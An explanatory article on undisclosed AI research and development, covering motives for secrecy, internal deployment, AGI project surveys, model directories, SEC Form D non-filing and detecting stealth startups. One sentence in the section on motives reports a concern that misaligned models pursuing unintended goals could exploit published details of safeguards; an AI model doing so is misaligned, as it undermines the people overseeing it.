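# Undisclosed AI research and development: how large it is and how it is detected

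## What undisclosed AI research is and why it is kept quiet

Undisclosed AI research and development is work on artificial intelligence that an organisation does without telling the public that the work exists, what it is for, or how large it is. Some of it happens in young, little-known companies, but more, probably much more, happens inside well-known ones. Both kinds are hard for outsiders to detect and measure, for different reasons. Outsiders can't study an unknown company until they find it, which depends on traces such as a funding notice or a group of engineers who have all changed employer. With a well-known company, the difficulty is working out how it uses its staff, money and computers.

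The larger share of undisclosed AI research is probably inside known companies. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work to build them, takes so many chips and so much capital that a company can hardly attempt it unnoticed, though it can still say very little about what it is doing.

Governments also keep AI work secret. The law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) described Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as having been the only AI company with models in the US military's classified systems. This establishes that the military has used AI in classified systems, but the amount of classified research remains unknown. Classified research is a separate subject from commercial research, which funding records, company accounts and chip counts can at least partly reveal.

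### Existence, content and size

A company may conceal that a project exists, what the project is doing, or how large it is, and may conceal one of these while being open about the others.

Luminar, a maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars, concealed its existence. In Stanford eCorner's *“Stealth Mode” Strategy* (2023), Luminar's founder, Austin Russell, describes five years with no press, interviews or public website. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, operates openly and collaborates with outside researchers, but The Logic reported that it withholds its proprietary training data and some of its performance improvements.

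Even famous companies tend not to disclose the size of their AI work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the developers of large general-purpose models, found them most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. Training compute is only part of research compute, which is all the computing power that a company uses for experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers. The other large use of computing power is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers for customers or for the company's own staff.

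The final training run is the run, or series of runs, that produces a released model. It is the part of research compute that an outsider can most easily connect with a product, but it is a small part. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that final runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, data that models generate for training other models, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Even a very well-known company can therefore spend most of its research compute on work that the public cannot see or use.

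That estimate measures spending, not calculations performed, and Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports. Some of the work funded by the remaining nine-tenths later appears in published papers. Not all of it is interesting, either. Denain and Wu note that experimental work involves failed jobs, debugging and machines that sit idle between runs.

### Startups, projects and models

A stealth startup is a company that has begun work but hides its existence, purpose or funding from the public. Mulagalijev's *What Is a Stealth Mode Startup, And Why Do Companies Use It?* distinguishes total from partial stealth. A startup that has a website and a named founder but says nothing about its product would be in partial stealth. An internal project is research that a known company has not announced.

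An unreleased model is an AI model that exists inside a company but is not available to the public, though the public may have heard of it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition in 2025. The result was public months before anyone outside the company could expect to use the model.

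Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model for real work, whether or not the public can use the model too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it more narrowly, confining the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects similar definitions from other researchers and from Meta. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that the narrow definition leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company but are also sold outside it. OpenAI, for example, has stated that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Under the narrow definition, such use stops counting as internal deployment once the model goes on sale,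 even if the company keeps using it in the same way. The broader definition is more useful for measuring hidden research because outsiders often know that a model exists but not how its developer uses it.

The two categories overlap. Anthropic reported that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, when the model was both unreleased and internally deployed.

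A survey's coverage is the share of its intended targets that it finds. A directory that lists 60 of 100 AI startups has 60 per cent coverage, but for undisclosed research nobody knows the total. A sampling frame is the list of organisations from which a survey chooses whom to question. A stealth startup missing from the list will never receive the questionnaire. A large technology company is almost certain to be listed, but it may report only a single total for all its research.

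Disclosure lag is the time between when work starts or finishes and when it becomes public. Its length depends on which starting point is used. Luminar's five years are counted from the company's founding. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's six months of safety work and iteration before releasing GPT-4 as an example of internal development, but those months are counted from a much later point in the work. With either starting point, a count of known projects will understate activity in the latest months.

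### Motives for silence

Competition is the motive AI researchers mention most. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them and asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research itself. Concern about helping competitors came up in 12 interviews, scarce computing power in 10, and preventing the spread of capabilities in 6. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. On a looser reading that includes models reserved for government use, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems internal.

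These forecasts cover one kind of model and come from the minority of the 182 people invited who agreed to be interviewed. But seven of the participants worked at frontier companies and four more used to, so the reasons participants gave deserve more weight than their percentages.

A company may withhold a model because computing power is scarce, even if it has nothing to hide. A chip that is answering customers' questions cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, which would give a company that believes it a reason not to release the model. Release also exposes a model to distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on its outputs. Another participant expected companies to distil their own best models, sell the smaller versions and keep the originals.

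Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recounts that, for about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT showed how much money AI products could make, the leading companies began asking staff to keep results to themselves and in some cases to stop publishing. By September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao feared that researchers in his field would likewise stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026).

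Patents and trade secrets encourage silence at different stages. In many countries, inventors lose the right to patent an invention if they describe it publicly before filing, so they need to keep quiet only until they file. A trade secret is legally protected only while its owner keeps it secret, so companies have reason to stay silent indefinitely about things that rivals could not easily work out from the finished product, such as the recipe for a training run. The investor's glossary at First Round Review recommends stealth mainly in fields where patents and research secrecy matter, and where founders want to keep even the idea of the product from competitors, and gives OpenAI's early work as an example. A smaller reason for silence is that advertising a successful team shows rivals whom to hire.

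Companies keep some research quiet for safety reasons. They may fear that others would misuse a capability, or that describing their safeguards would help attackers get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could exploit the same information. The safety motive is hard to separate from the commercial one, since both lead to the same decision and safety is the more acceptable reason to give in public. Companies may also stay quiet to avoid scrutiny from regulators, since admitting that they let models work with little human supervision may attract officials' attention. Charnock and colleagues report a warning that a duty to publish findings could discourage companies from looking too closely at their own practices.

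Other reasons for keeping research quiet are not strategic. An idea may not work, and founders who haven't announced it don't have to retract it. Russell advised founders to iterate quietly until they have an impressive product to show. Inside the large companies, writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, lists time and the effort of publishing among the explanations for unpublished safety work. A good deal of undisclosed research probably stays unpublished for reasons like these, without anyone having decided to hide it.

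### What makes companies speak

The need for money is the strongest pressure against secrecy. It came up in 10 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, as often as scarce computing power did. A startup founder they interviewed thought that researchers overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to keep raising enormous sums and investors want to see growing revenue. Stealth startups have the same problem on a smaller scale. Mulagalijev says stealth makes hiring and fundraising harder, and First Round Review warns that a company leaving stealth starts with no public awareness and may have spent years on the wrong product.

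AI companies release models and talk about them partly to win customers. They don't have much expertise in most of the fields where their models might be useful, so they can earn more by selling access than by trying to do everything themselves. Prestige also matters. Some participants described a culture of boasting about capabilities and said that insiders leak milestones. The possibility of government intervention came up in seven of the interviews, and laws in California, New York and the European Union already call for some reporting on internal use.

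These pressures favour some kinds of disclosure over others. Investors and prospective employees want to know what a model can do, and a test score shows this without revealing how the company built the model or what else it tried. Consistent with this, the Foundation Model Transparency Index finds that developers tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about data and compute. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the index added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, so it is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it appears.

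### The legal default

By default, a US company usually discloses very little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tells investors that it does not have information about every company that sells shares. A private company can raise money under section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act and file nothing with the SEC. If it uses Regulation D, a common exemption, it files a short notice, Form D, but no substantive account of its business. Two other exemptions, Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding, do require financial statements.

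A company must start reporting regularly to the public when it lists its shares on an exchange or completes a registered public offering. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company that has done neither must still register once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people whom the rules treat as wealthy or expert enough to need less protection). The company need not count people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, so an AI company that pays thousands of staff partly in shares can become very large without publishing accounts.

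These rules are meant to protect investors who trade in a company's securities, as the Federal Register's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) restates. Informing the public about research is at most a side effect. That effect can still be large when a company goes public, because it must first publish a prospectus, a document with audited accounts that in the United States is called Form S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, disclosing its finances in full for the first time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had gone public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

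Even a listed company need not say much about its research. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), a handbook on the American accounting rules, quotes the basic requirement that financial statements give the total research and development cost charged to expense in each period. A single figure is enough, however many projects it covers. The SEC expects more detail where companies explain significant changes in their results, and its staff often ask for a breakdown by product or programme, by internal and external spending, or by type of expense.

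A new accounting rule will require listed companies to disclose somewhat more about their spending in financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. They must divide expense lines such as research and development into categories that include employee pay, depreciation and amortisation, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*. The rule does not require a division by project, and it exempts private companies. It also has no separate category for rented computing power, on which many AI developers rely. Much of that spending may therefore end up in the remainder, for which a company has to give a single amount and a written description of its contents.

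## Counts of AI projects made from public sources

The most direct way to measure AI research is to count the projects found in public sources. Nobody appears to have done this for the whole of AI, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, has done it twice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Both surveys came out before ChatGPT and are now out of date. They remain useful because the second survey found many projects that the first had missed, which gives a rare measurement of how incomplete such a count can be.

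### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Baum tried to identify every active AGI project and found 45, in 30 countries. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, Google and Google Scholar, then followed up the leads. Most of these sources cover academic work.

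In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the count, adding Crunchbase (a database of companies and their funding), GitHub (where programmers share code), and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. They call this a lower bound because they relied on openly published information and searched in English.

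The number of active projects hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, although the surveys' counts rose by 60 per cent, from 45 to 72. The 2020 team also used everything they now knew to recount the projects active in 2017, and arrived at 70. Nearly all the apparent growth came from better searching. Of the 39 active projects that were new in the second survey, 26 came from the added sources.

To count as active, a project needed a visible update within the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update did not have to show technical progress, since the research might be going on in private. A project that disbanded in 2019 still counts as active in 2020, so the 72 projects were all running at some point between 2018 and 2020, but fewer may have been running on any one day.

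The rule about subject matter was much stricter. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. There was too much deep learning research to assess project by project. OpenAI and DeepMind qualified, but Google Brain, then Google's other large AI group, did not. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the picture would change substantially if deep learning could lead to AGI. Today's frontier models came from deep learning, so the rule excluded much of the work that turned out to matter most from the 2020 count.

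### What the first survey missed

Fitzgerald and colleagues kept all 45 projects from the first survey and added 25 that it had missed, of which 24 were still active in 2020 and one had since stopped. The first survey therefore found 64 per cent of the 70 projects now listed. Its true coverage was probably lower, because the list of 70 is probably incomplete too.

The missed projects were mostly small. The size figures that Fitzgerald and colleagues give for the two sets of 2017 projects allow a comparison:

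| Size of project (approximate full-time staff) | Active in 2017, as known by 2020 | Found by the 2017 survey | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 or fewer) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small to medium (5 to 15) | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Larger (30 or more) | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Missing a third of the projects therefore meant missing much less than a third of the research. If each project had a staff at the midpoint of its size band, and each of the four largest had 100 people, the missed projects would have employed about 14 per cent of the total staff. This estimate is rough, partly because the size bands also reflect funding and publications. The last row of the table shows only that no large project missed by the first survey had been discovered by 2020. A large project that was still secret would not appear in either column.

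The first survey found 20 of the 21 known academic projects but only 11 of the 32 in private companies. It found 25 of the 32 projects that published code but only 17 of the 35 that did not. Part of this must be due to Baum's reliance on journals and conferences, and small companies would be harder to find in any case. Still, the results suggest that counts from public sources tend to make a field look more academic and more open than it is.

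Six of the 25 missed projects could not have been found in 2017 because their websites went online later, although the sites or other records gave an earlier starting date. Fitzgerald and colleagues established when the sites went online from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. The six may have been stealth startups, or they may have been slow to put up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six active projects were similarly invisible in 2020.

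The inferred figure of six looks more like a minimum than a best guess, because it counts only projects that became visible within three years and that the second survey then found. It leaves out teams that worked quietly and gave up, and teams that stayed hidden until 2022. The figure could also be too high, since the starting dates often come from the projects themselves, and founders may give dates that are too early.

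The survey does not cover secret military programmes, so its findings on military involvement are good evidence about the 72 listed projects but very weak evidence about any others. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections at nine of the projects, mostly through funding for basic research. They ruled out such connections at two and could not tell for the other 61. They concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that a serious programme of that kind might well be classified.

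Counts can also be too high. For the 2020 count, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 further projects that described themselves as working on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little or no sign of doing so. Most were small companies with profiles on Crunchbase or GitHub. The team suspected that some were using the term to attract attention, for example from search engines, and excluded all 39. Including them would have raised the total from 72 to 111.

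According to the survey, some of those 39 may have been doing real work in private. An empty company and a secretive one can look much the same from outside, because both have a short profile, a grand aim and nothing to show. Excluding all 39 risks missing some hidden research, but including them all would certainly have inflated the count.

### Estimating what is on neither list

Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. It is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it for wild animals: they catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many of the second batch already carry a mark. With lists of projects, the estimate is

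N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the estimated total.

In a hypothetical example, one team lists 40 projects, another lists 50, and 20 projects appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's projects. If it also found half of all the other projects, its 50 are half of the total, which would be about 100 (40 × 50 / 20). The two lists together contain 70 different projects, so about 30 are on neither.

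The same calculation does not work for the two AGI surveys, because Fitzgerald and colleagues used Baum's survey as one of their sources. The first list of 2017 projects has 45 names, the second has 70, and all 45 names on the first are also on the second. The formula gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, which is the length of the second list and would mean that no projects are missing. The overlap would have been complete whatever the true number of projects. The method needs two teams that search independently and compare their lists only at the end.

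Independent searches would help, but secrecy would still distort the estimate, because the formula assumes that every project is equally likely to be found. In practice, some are far more conspicuous than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 projects, and that each team finds 80 per cent of the 50 conspicuous ones and 20 per cent of the 50 obscure ones. Each list will then have about 50 names, with about 34 in common, and the estimate will be about 74. It is too low because both teams keep finding the same conspicuous projects, and the overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were.

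A project that leaves no public trace can't appear on either list. If 60 such projects existed alongside the 100 in the first invented example, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 100. Capture-recapture can therefore estimate how many findable projects the searchers overlooked, but not how many projects were impossible to find. It can also overestimate the total if, for example, one team reads only journals and the other searches only company databases, because their lists will then share few names.

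### Later lists of organisations

There appears to have been no full count of AGI projects since the 2020 survey. Repeating it would be harder now because deep learning research, which was already too plentiful to survey in 2020, has become most of the field. Existing lists of organisations have narrower aims.

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes work at some 30 organisations in China. Hannas, Chang and colleagues selected the organisations by their professional status, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent, using Chinese internet sources they judged reliable. The report's scope is broader than that of the AGI surveys and includes mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to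 computers.

The 2020 survey had found only five AGI projects based in China, plus four with a Chinese partner. The Georgetown researchers' count of 30 is probably higher partly because they could read the Chinese sources. But they were also writing two years later and used a wider definition, so the difference does not measure how many projects the 2020 survey missed.

The two lists can be compared directly on Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project there in 2020 and found none. According to Hannas and colleagues, Alibaba's research academy announced an AI model in June 2021 with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and the goal of making it the world's leading AGI model. It is unclear whether that work had begun when Fitzgerald and colleagues searched. If it had, a deliberate search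 failed to find an internal project at one of the best-known companies in the world; otherwise, the survey was correct but out of date within a year.

Hannas and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. They present it as a starting point for a monitoring system, and acknowledge that they might have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". In the second case, the evidence may be public but in a language or specialist literature that the people compiling the list do not follow. More searching would help with that, but not with an organisation that publishes nothing and declares no intentions, because it would not meet the list's criteria. Because the list counts declarations of intent, it may also include some organisations whose plans are well ahead of their research.

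Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which the research organisation was still updating in November 2026, covers the revenue, funding, staff and computing power of "many of the key players". It is useful for studying well-known companies. Finding younger and more obscure ones requires venture-capital databases and similar records.

### Directories of published models

Other directories count finished models instead of projects or organisations. The most widely used figures are in Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, which counts 102 notable AI models for 2025. The United States produced 59 of them and China 35. Companies alone produced 93, and universities alone produced two. Stanford HAI takes the data from Epoch AI and warns that they are "not a census" of all models.

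Epoch AI's database has more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950, many more than the notable models alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand from publications, press releases and news. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model must learn from data, its developer must have trained it, and there must be "reliable documentation of its existence". The last requirement excludes every model that a company has kept secret.

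Epoch AI's test for notability favours public work even more. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised task, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch AI's staff can add others at their discretion. A secret model has no citations or public users. It might well qualify on cost or performance, but only after somebody had revealed it.

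Epoch AI's *Records* lists "unreleased" as one of the database's categories of access, so the database can include an unreleased model if its developer has announced it or written a paper about it. The unreleased models in the database will therefore be those that companies chose to talk about or that became known in other ways, and they are unlikely to be typical of those it leaves out.

The number of entries is a poor guide to how much research a company does, even if the company announces all its models. When a model comes in several sizes, or its developer saved several versions during training, Epoch AI generally records the one that used the most computing power. Most trial runs and abandoned experiments have no entry. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 20 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic with seven, but the difference may reflect how often the two companies release models more than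 how much research they do.

The most recent figures are the least complete. An earlier version of the same Stanford HAI chapter used Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026 and gave 95 notable models for 2025. The later version used data from 22 April and gave 102. A chart in both versions shows 98 models for 2024, so ten weeks of additions turned an apparent fall into a small rise, although the text of the later version still describes a fall. The national counts rose by a larger proportion, from 50 to 59 for the United States and from five to eight for South Korea.

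Those additions were models dated 2025 that Epoch AI had not yet recorded or had not yet judged notable, not secret models that had since been revealed. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days but says that less prominent ones can take months. This delay begins once a model is public, so it adds to the disclosure lag. A fall in the latest year's count is therefore weak evidence that companies are building less or hiding more.

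### Known models with missing details

When a company releases a model without saying much about how it was made, the model is still counted, but much of its entry stays blank. Of the 3,731 models covered by *Records*, 64 per cent have a figure for the number of parameters, 38 per cent for training compute, 23 per cent for the number of chips, 15 per cent for training time and 6 per cent for cost. These percentages do not measure secrecy, because many of the gaps will be for old or minor models whose developers never thought the information worth reporting.

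Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size.

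Companies publish some of the information late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was so late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers raised the matter. By contrast, AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from second-to-last in 2023 to first in 2025 among the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored in every edition.

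Missing details can create false trends. Reported parameter counts rose steeply until 2022 and have since stayed near one trillion, but Stanford HAI thinks these figures probably understate growth because the companies most likely to have built larger models have stopped reporting model sizes. The published figures are therefore less and less representative of the frontier.

Training compute is a more reliable measure because outsiders can estimate it, though they need some information about the training or the model. Epoch AI's example is Llama 2, a Meta model whose developers disclosed a good deal. Meta reported about 1.72 million hours of chip time for the largest version. Multiplying this by the chips' maximum speed, and assuming that they averaged 40 per cent of it, gives about 7.7 × 10²³ calculations. The other method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes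 roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ calculations. The two estimates are within 10 per cent of each other.

If a developer discloses neither the chip time nor the size of the model and its data, both calculations require guesswork. Epoch AI may then rely on partial information about hardware, on leaks, or on a comparison of the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It labels each entry by how reliable the estimate is. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of three, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. These margins apply in either direction, so the top of a speculative range is 900 times the bottom.

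Test scores are an uncertain basis for estimating training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies often explain little about how they run their evaluations and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. A model may also score well because its developer found a more efficient way to train it, in which case an estimate based on the score would be too high. The errors can go in either direction, but they are largest for the companies that disclose least, which weakens comparisons between both companies and countries. For example, Stanford HAI's figures show US models using more training compute than Chinese ones, but it cautions that it can't fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because US developers have not reported the numbers.

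Even if Epoch AI had a compute figure for every model, most research compute would still be uncounted. Each figure covers the training that produced the model, including any later fine-tuning, but not the rest of the developer's research. In 2024, OpenAI spent far more on that other research than on the training that produced its models.

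## Stealth startups seen through funding, filings and staff moves

Directories can only list organisations that have published something. A stealth startup may publish nothing for years, but it still has to become a legal entity, raise money and hire people, and each of these steps can leave a record. Some records appear within days and others after a year and a half, though a careful founder can lawfully avoid most of them.

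### Registers, patents and premises

Incorporation is usually a startup's first public filing. In Britain the national register, Companies House, publishes a new company's name, address and directors within days, and anyone who controls more than a quarter of it. Delaware, where most venture-backed US startups incorporate, publishes only a name, an incorporation date and an agent who may act for thousands of companies. But when a Delaware company creates a new class of preferred shares, which venture investors usually want, it must file an amended charter that anyone can buy. The charter normally gives the number of shares and their original price, so an analyst can work out the most the round could have raised.

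Founders can make a startup harder to spot in company filings by choosing a meaningless name, having an associate act as the first director, or borrowing on notes that later convert into shares, which delays the new charter.

Patents reveal the most about the research itself, but they are published late. Most patent offices publish an application, with the inventors' names and a technical description, 18 months after the earliest filing date. A US applicant who does not intend to file abroad can ask the patent office not to publish the application before granting the patent, and a company that relies on trade secrets never applies.

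Trademark applications become public much sooner, usually appearing in the US register within days, and they give a name and a broad description of the product. A company can delay this by filing first in a country whose register is hard to search, since it then has six months to file in the United States and keep the earlier filing date. Trademarks can also mislead. On 17 November 2025, the day the press first reported Jeff Bezos's startup Project Prometheus, somebody else apparently applied to register the same name for an AI company.

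Leases and job advertisements show where a company is, roughly how large it expects to become and which skills it wants, but they appear only once it is ready to grow. A startup can sublet a few rooms under an unremarkable name, and it may never need to advertise if it recruits a team of 40 from the founders' former colleagues.

### The US notice of a private share sale

Form D is potentially more useful than any of these because it records how much money a company has raised. A company that sells shares under Regulation D must file one within 15 days of the first sale. According to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024), the 15 days start when the first investor is "irrevocably contractually committed to invest", so months of negotiation can come before then. The notice is public. It names the directors, executive officers and promoters, and gives the industry, the type of securities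 and the amount sold, but it does not name the investors or describe the technology. The SEC's *What is Form D?* (2024) says that some details from the company's earlier application to use the filing system may become public before the notice does.

A founder can lawfully avoid the notice by relying directly on section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the general exemption for private sales. The investors must be sophisticated or able to bear the risk, have access to the kind of information a prospectus contains, and agree not to resell to the public. Regulation D also exempts a company from most state-level rules. Without it, a company may have to seek exemptions in every state where it has investors, which is much more work with 20 investors in 10 states than with two rich backers in one.

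Other companies probably use Regulation D without filing. Under SEC staff guidance, reproduced by PwC, filing is required but is not a condition of the exemption, so a company that fails to file can still sell its shares. The law firm BCLP notes that failing to file is still a violation, and that the SEC has brought cases over it.

### How often companies skip the notice

*Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, by Hanley and Yu, is the main study of this kind of secrecy. They took 44,049 venture capital rounds, raised by 18,849 companies from 2009 to 2019, from the commercial database VentureXpert. They then searched the SEC's records for a Form D with a matching name and location within 90 days of each round. They found none for about 58 per cent of the rounds, though their count of 16,969 matched rounds would put the share nearer 61 per cent. More than half of the companies never filed a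 Form D.

The share of money raised without a notice is probably somewhat smaller, because large rounds are more likely to have one. Companies that never filed were 54 per cent of the total but raised about 44 per cent of the money, since they averaged $29 million over all their rounds, compared with $43 million for companies that filed at least once. Companies that filed also left out about a quarter of their rounds, so the total share of money without a notice is higher than 44 per cent.

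When companies do file notices, they usually do so promptly. About 80 per cent of the notices filed within six months met the 15-day deadline, and Hanley and Yu dropped only 520 rounds because the notice came after six months. However, a company's first notice does not reliably show when it began raising money, since 1,776 companies did not file for their early rounds but filed consistently afterwards.

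Some companies that filed no Form D may have lawfully used another exemption. Hanley and Yu tested this in California, which requires its own notice from many companies that do not use Regulation D. They looked at rounds in which a company based in the state sold shares to at least one Californian venture firm without filing a Form D. In over 54 per cent of these rounds, they found no state notice either. Many companies seem to file neither notice and to run little risk by not filing. In 2014 and 2015, about 5,000 companies in the sample did not file. An earlier study found 210 SEC cases over unregistered offerings in those two years, and almost all of them involved more serious misconduct.

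Companies were more likely to file a Form D when a round was large, when it had many investors spread over several states, and when the press had already written about them. After allowing for other differences, Hanley and Yu found that early-stage and high-technology companies were less likely to file. Filing also fell after the SEC made it electronic, which made the notices easy to search. The American Bar Association had warned of this in 2007, reporting that some venture funds already barred the companies they backed from filing without the funds' consent. Form D is therefore least useful for detecting young technology companies with a few well-connected investors, and many AI startups fit that description.

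One reason startups don't file a Form D is fear of lawsuits. Companies that filed were more likely to face claims from patent trolls, firms that buy patents in order to sue over them. When states passed laws against such suits, filing rose. In Croft's *The Case of the Missing Form D*, Yu stresses that these claims are only the consequence of filing for which the researchers had excellent data, and may not be the most important one.

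All 44,049 rounds were in a commercial database, which gathers them from surveys of investors, government filings, press releases and its own reporters. Companies that didn't file a notice with the SEC had often let their investors report the round to a data vendor, whose subscribers could look it up. The study can't include companies that hid their rounds from both the SEC and the database. It may also slightly overstate the number of missing notices, because a company that filed under another legal name would appear not to have filed.

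The non-filers also had fewer patent applications, averaging two compared with five for the filers. They may have had less to patent or preferred secrecy. Either way, a company that leaves one trace tends to leave others, so searching several registers reveals fewer additional companies than an analyst might hope.

Investors' disclosures could fill some of the gaps, but secretive funds avoid investors who must disclose. Duke University's *The Value of Privacy and the Choice of Limited Partners* (2022) reports that after US court rulings in late 2002 forced some large public investors to reveal the returns of the venture funds they had invested in, the most successful venture firms dropped those investors and took money from private and foreign ones. *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them*, by Alon-Beck and Livingstone, describes special purpose vehicles, companies that pool money for a single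 investment, as a way for startups to raise large sums while staying private. The startup then has one name on its list of shareholders where it might have had dozens.

### Researchers who change jobs

When a startup's founders come from a leading AI company, their departure is often the first public trace of the startup. An outsider can detect such departures by listing the researchers named on a laboratory's papers, checking their LinkedIn profiles every month, and looking for several colleagues who leave at about the same time without naming a new employer. This can uncover a company before it has raised any money. The method becomes less effective as laboratories publish less, because the list omits researchers who have never appeared on a paper.

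LinkedIn data reported by Sifted showed that the number of people listing a "stealth startup" as their employer more than tripled in two years. Sifted links the rise partly to a slowdown in venture funding, so the number of people may have grown without a matching growth in money. Some of these profiles may also belong to people who are between jobs and have an idea. Staff at a truly secretive company can leave their old employer on their profile, or have no profile.

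Tracking departures can also make a startup look further along than it is. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise about $200 million for a drug-discovery company. The company had no name or product, and Wang disputed the figures and the description. A database that listed this report as a funding round would have included money that investors had not yet agreed to provide.

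### Five startups from founding to confirmation

Prometheus, formerly Project Prometheus, is developing AI tools for designing and manufacturing physical products. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj* (2026) that the work began in late 2024. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that at about that time Bajaj discussed a collaboration over dinner with two researchers, Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik. He later discussed with them an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus" that outlined more than $2 billion in funding. They turned the offer down. So at least two outsiders knew the company's name and rough scale, probably well before the public did.

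The first public report of the company came on 17 November 2025. *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (Lichtenberg, 2025) relayed a New York Times story that cited three people familiar with the company and put its funding at $6.2 billion. Bajaj's LinkedIn profile also named the company, but details such as when it had started and where it would be based were hard to find.

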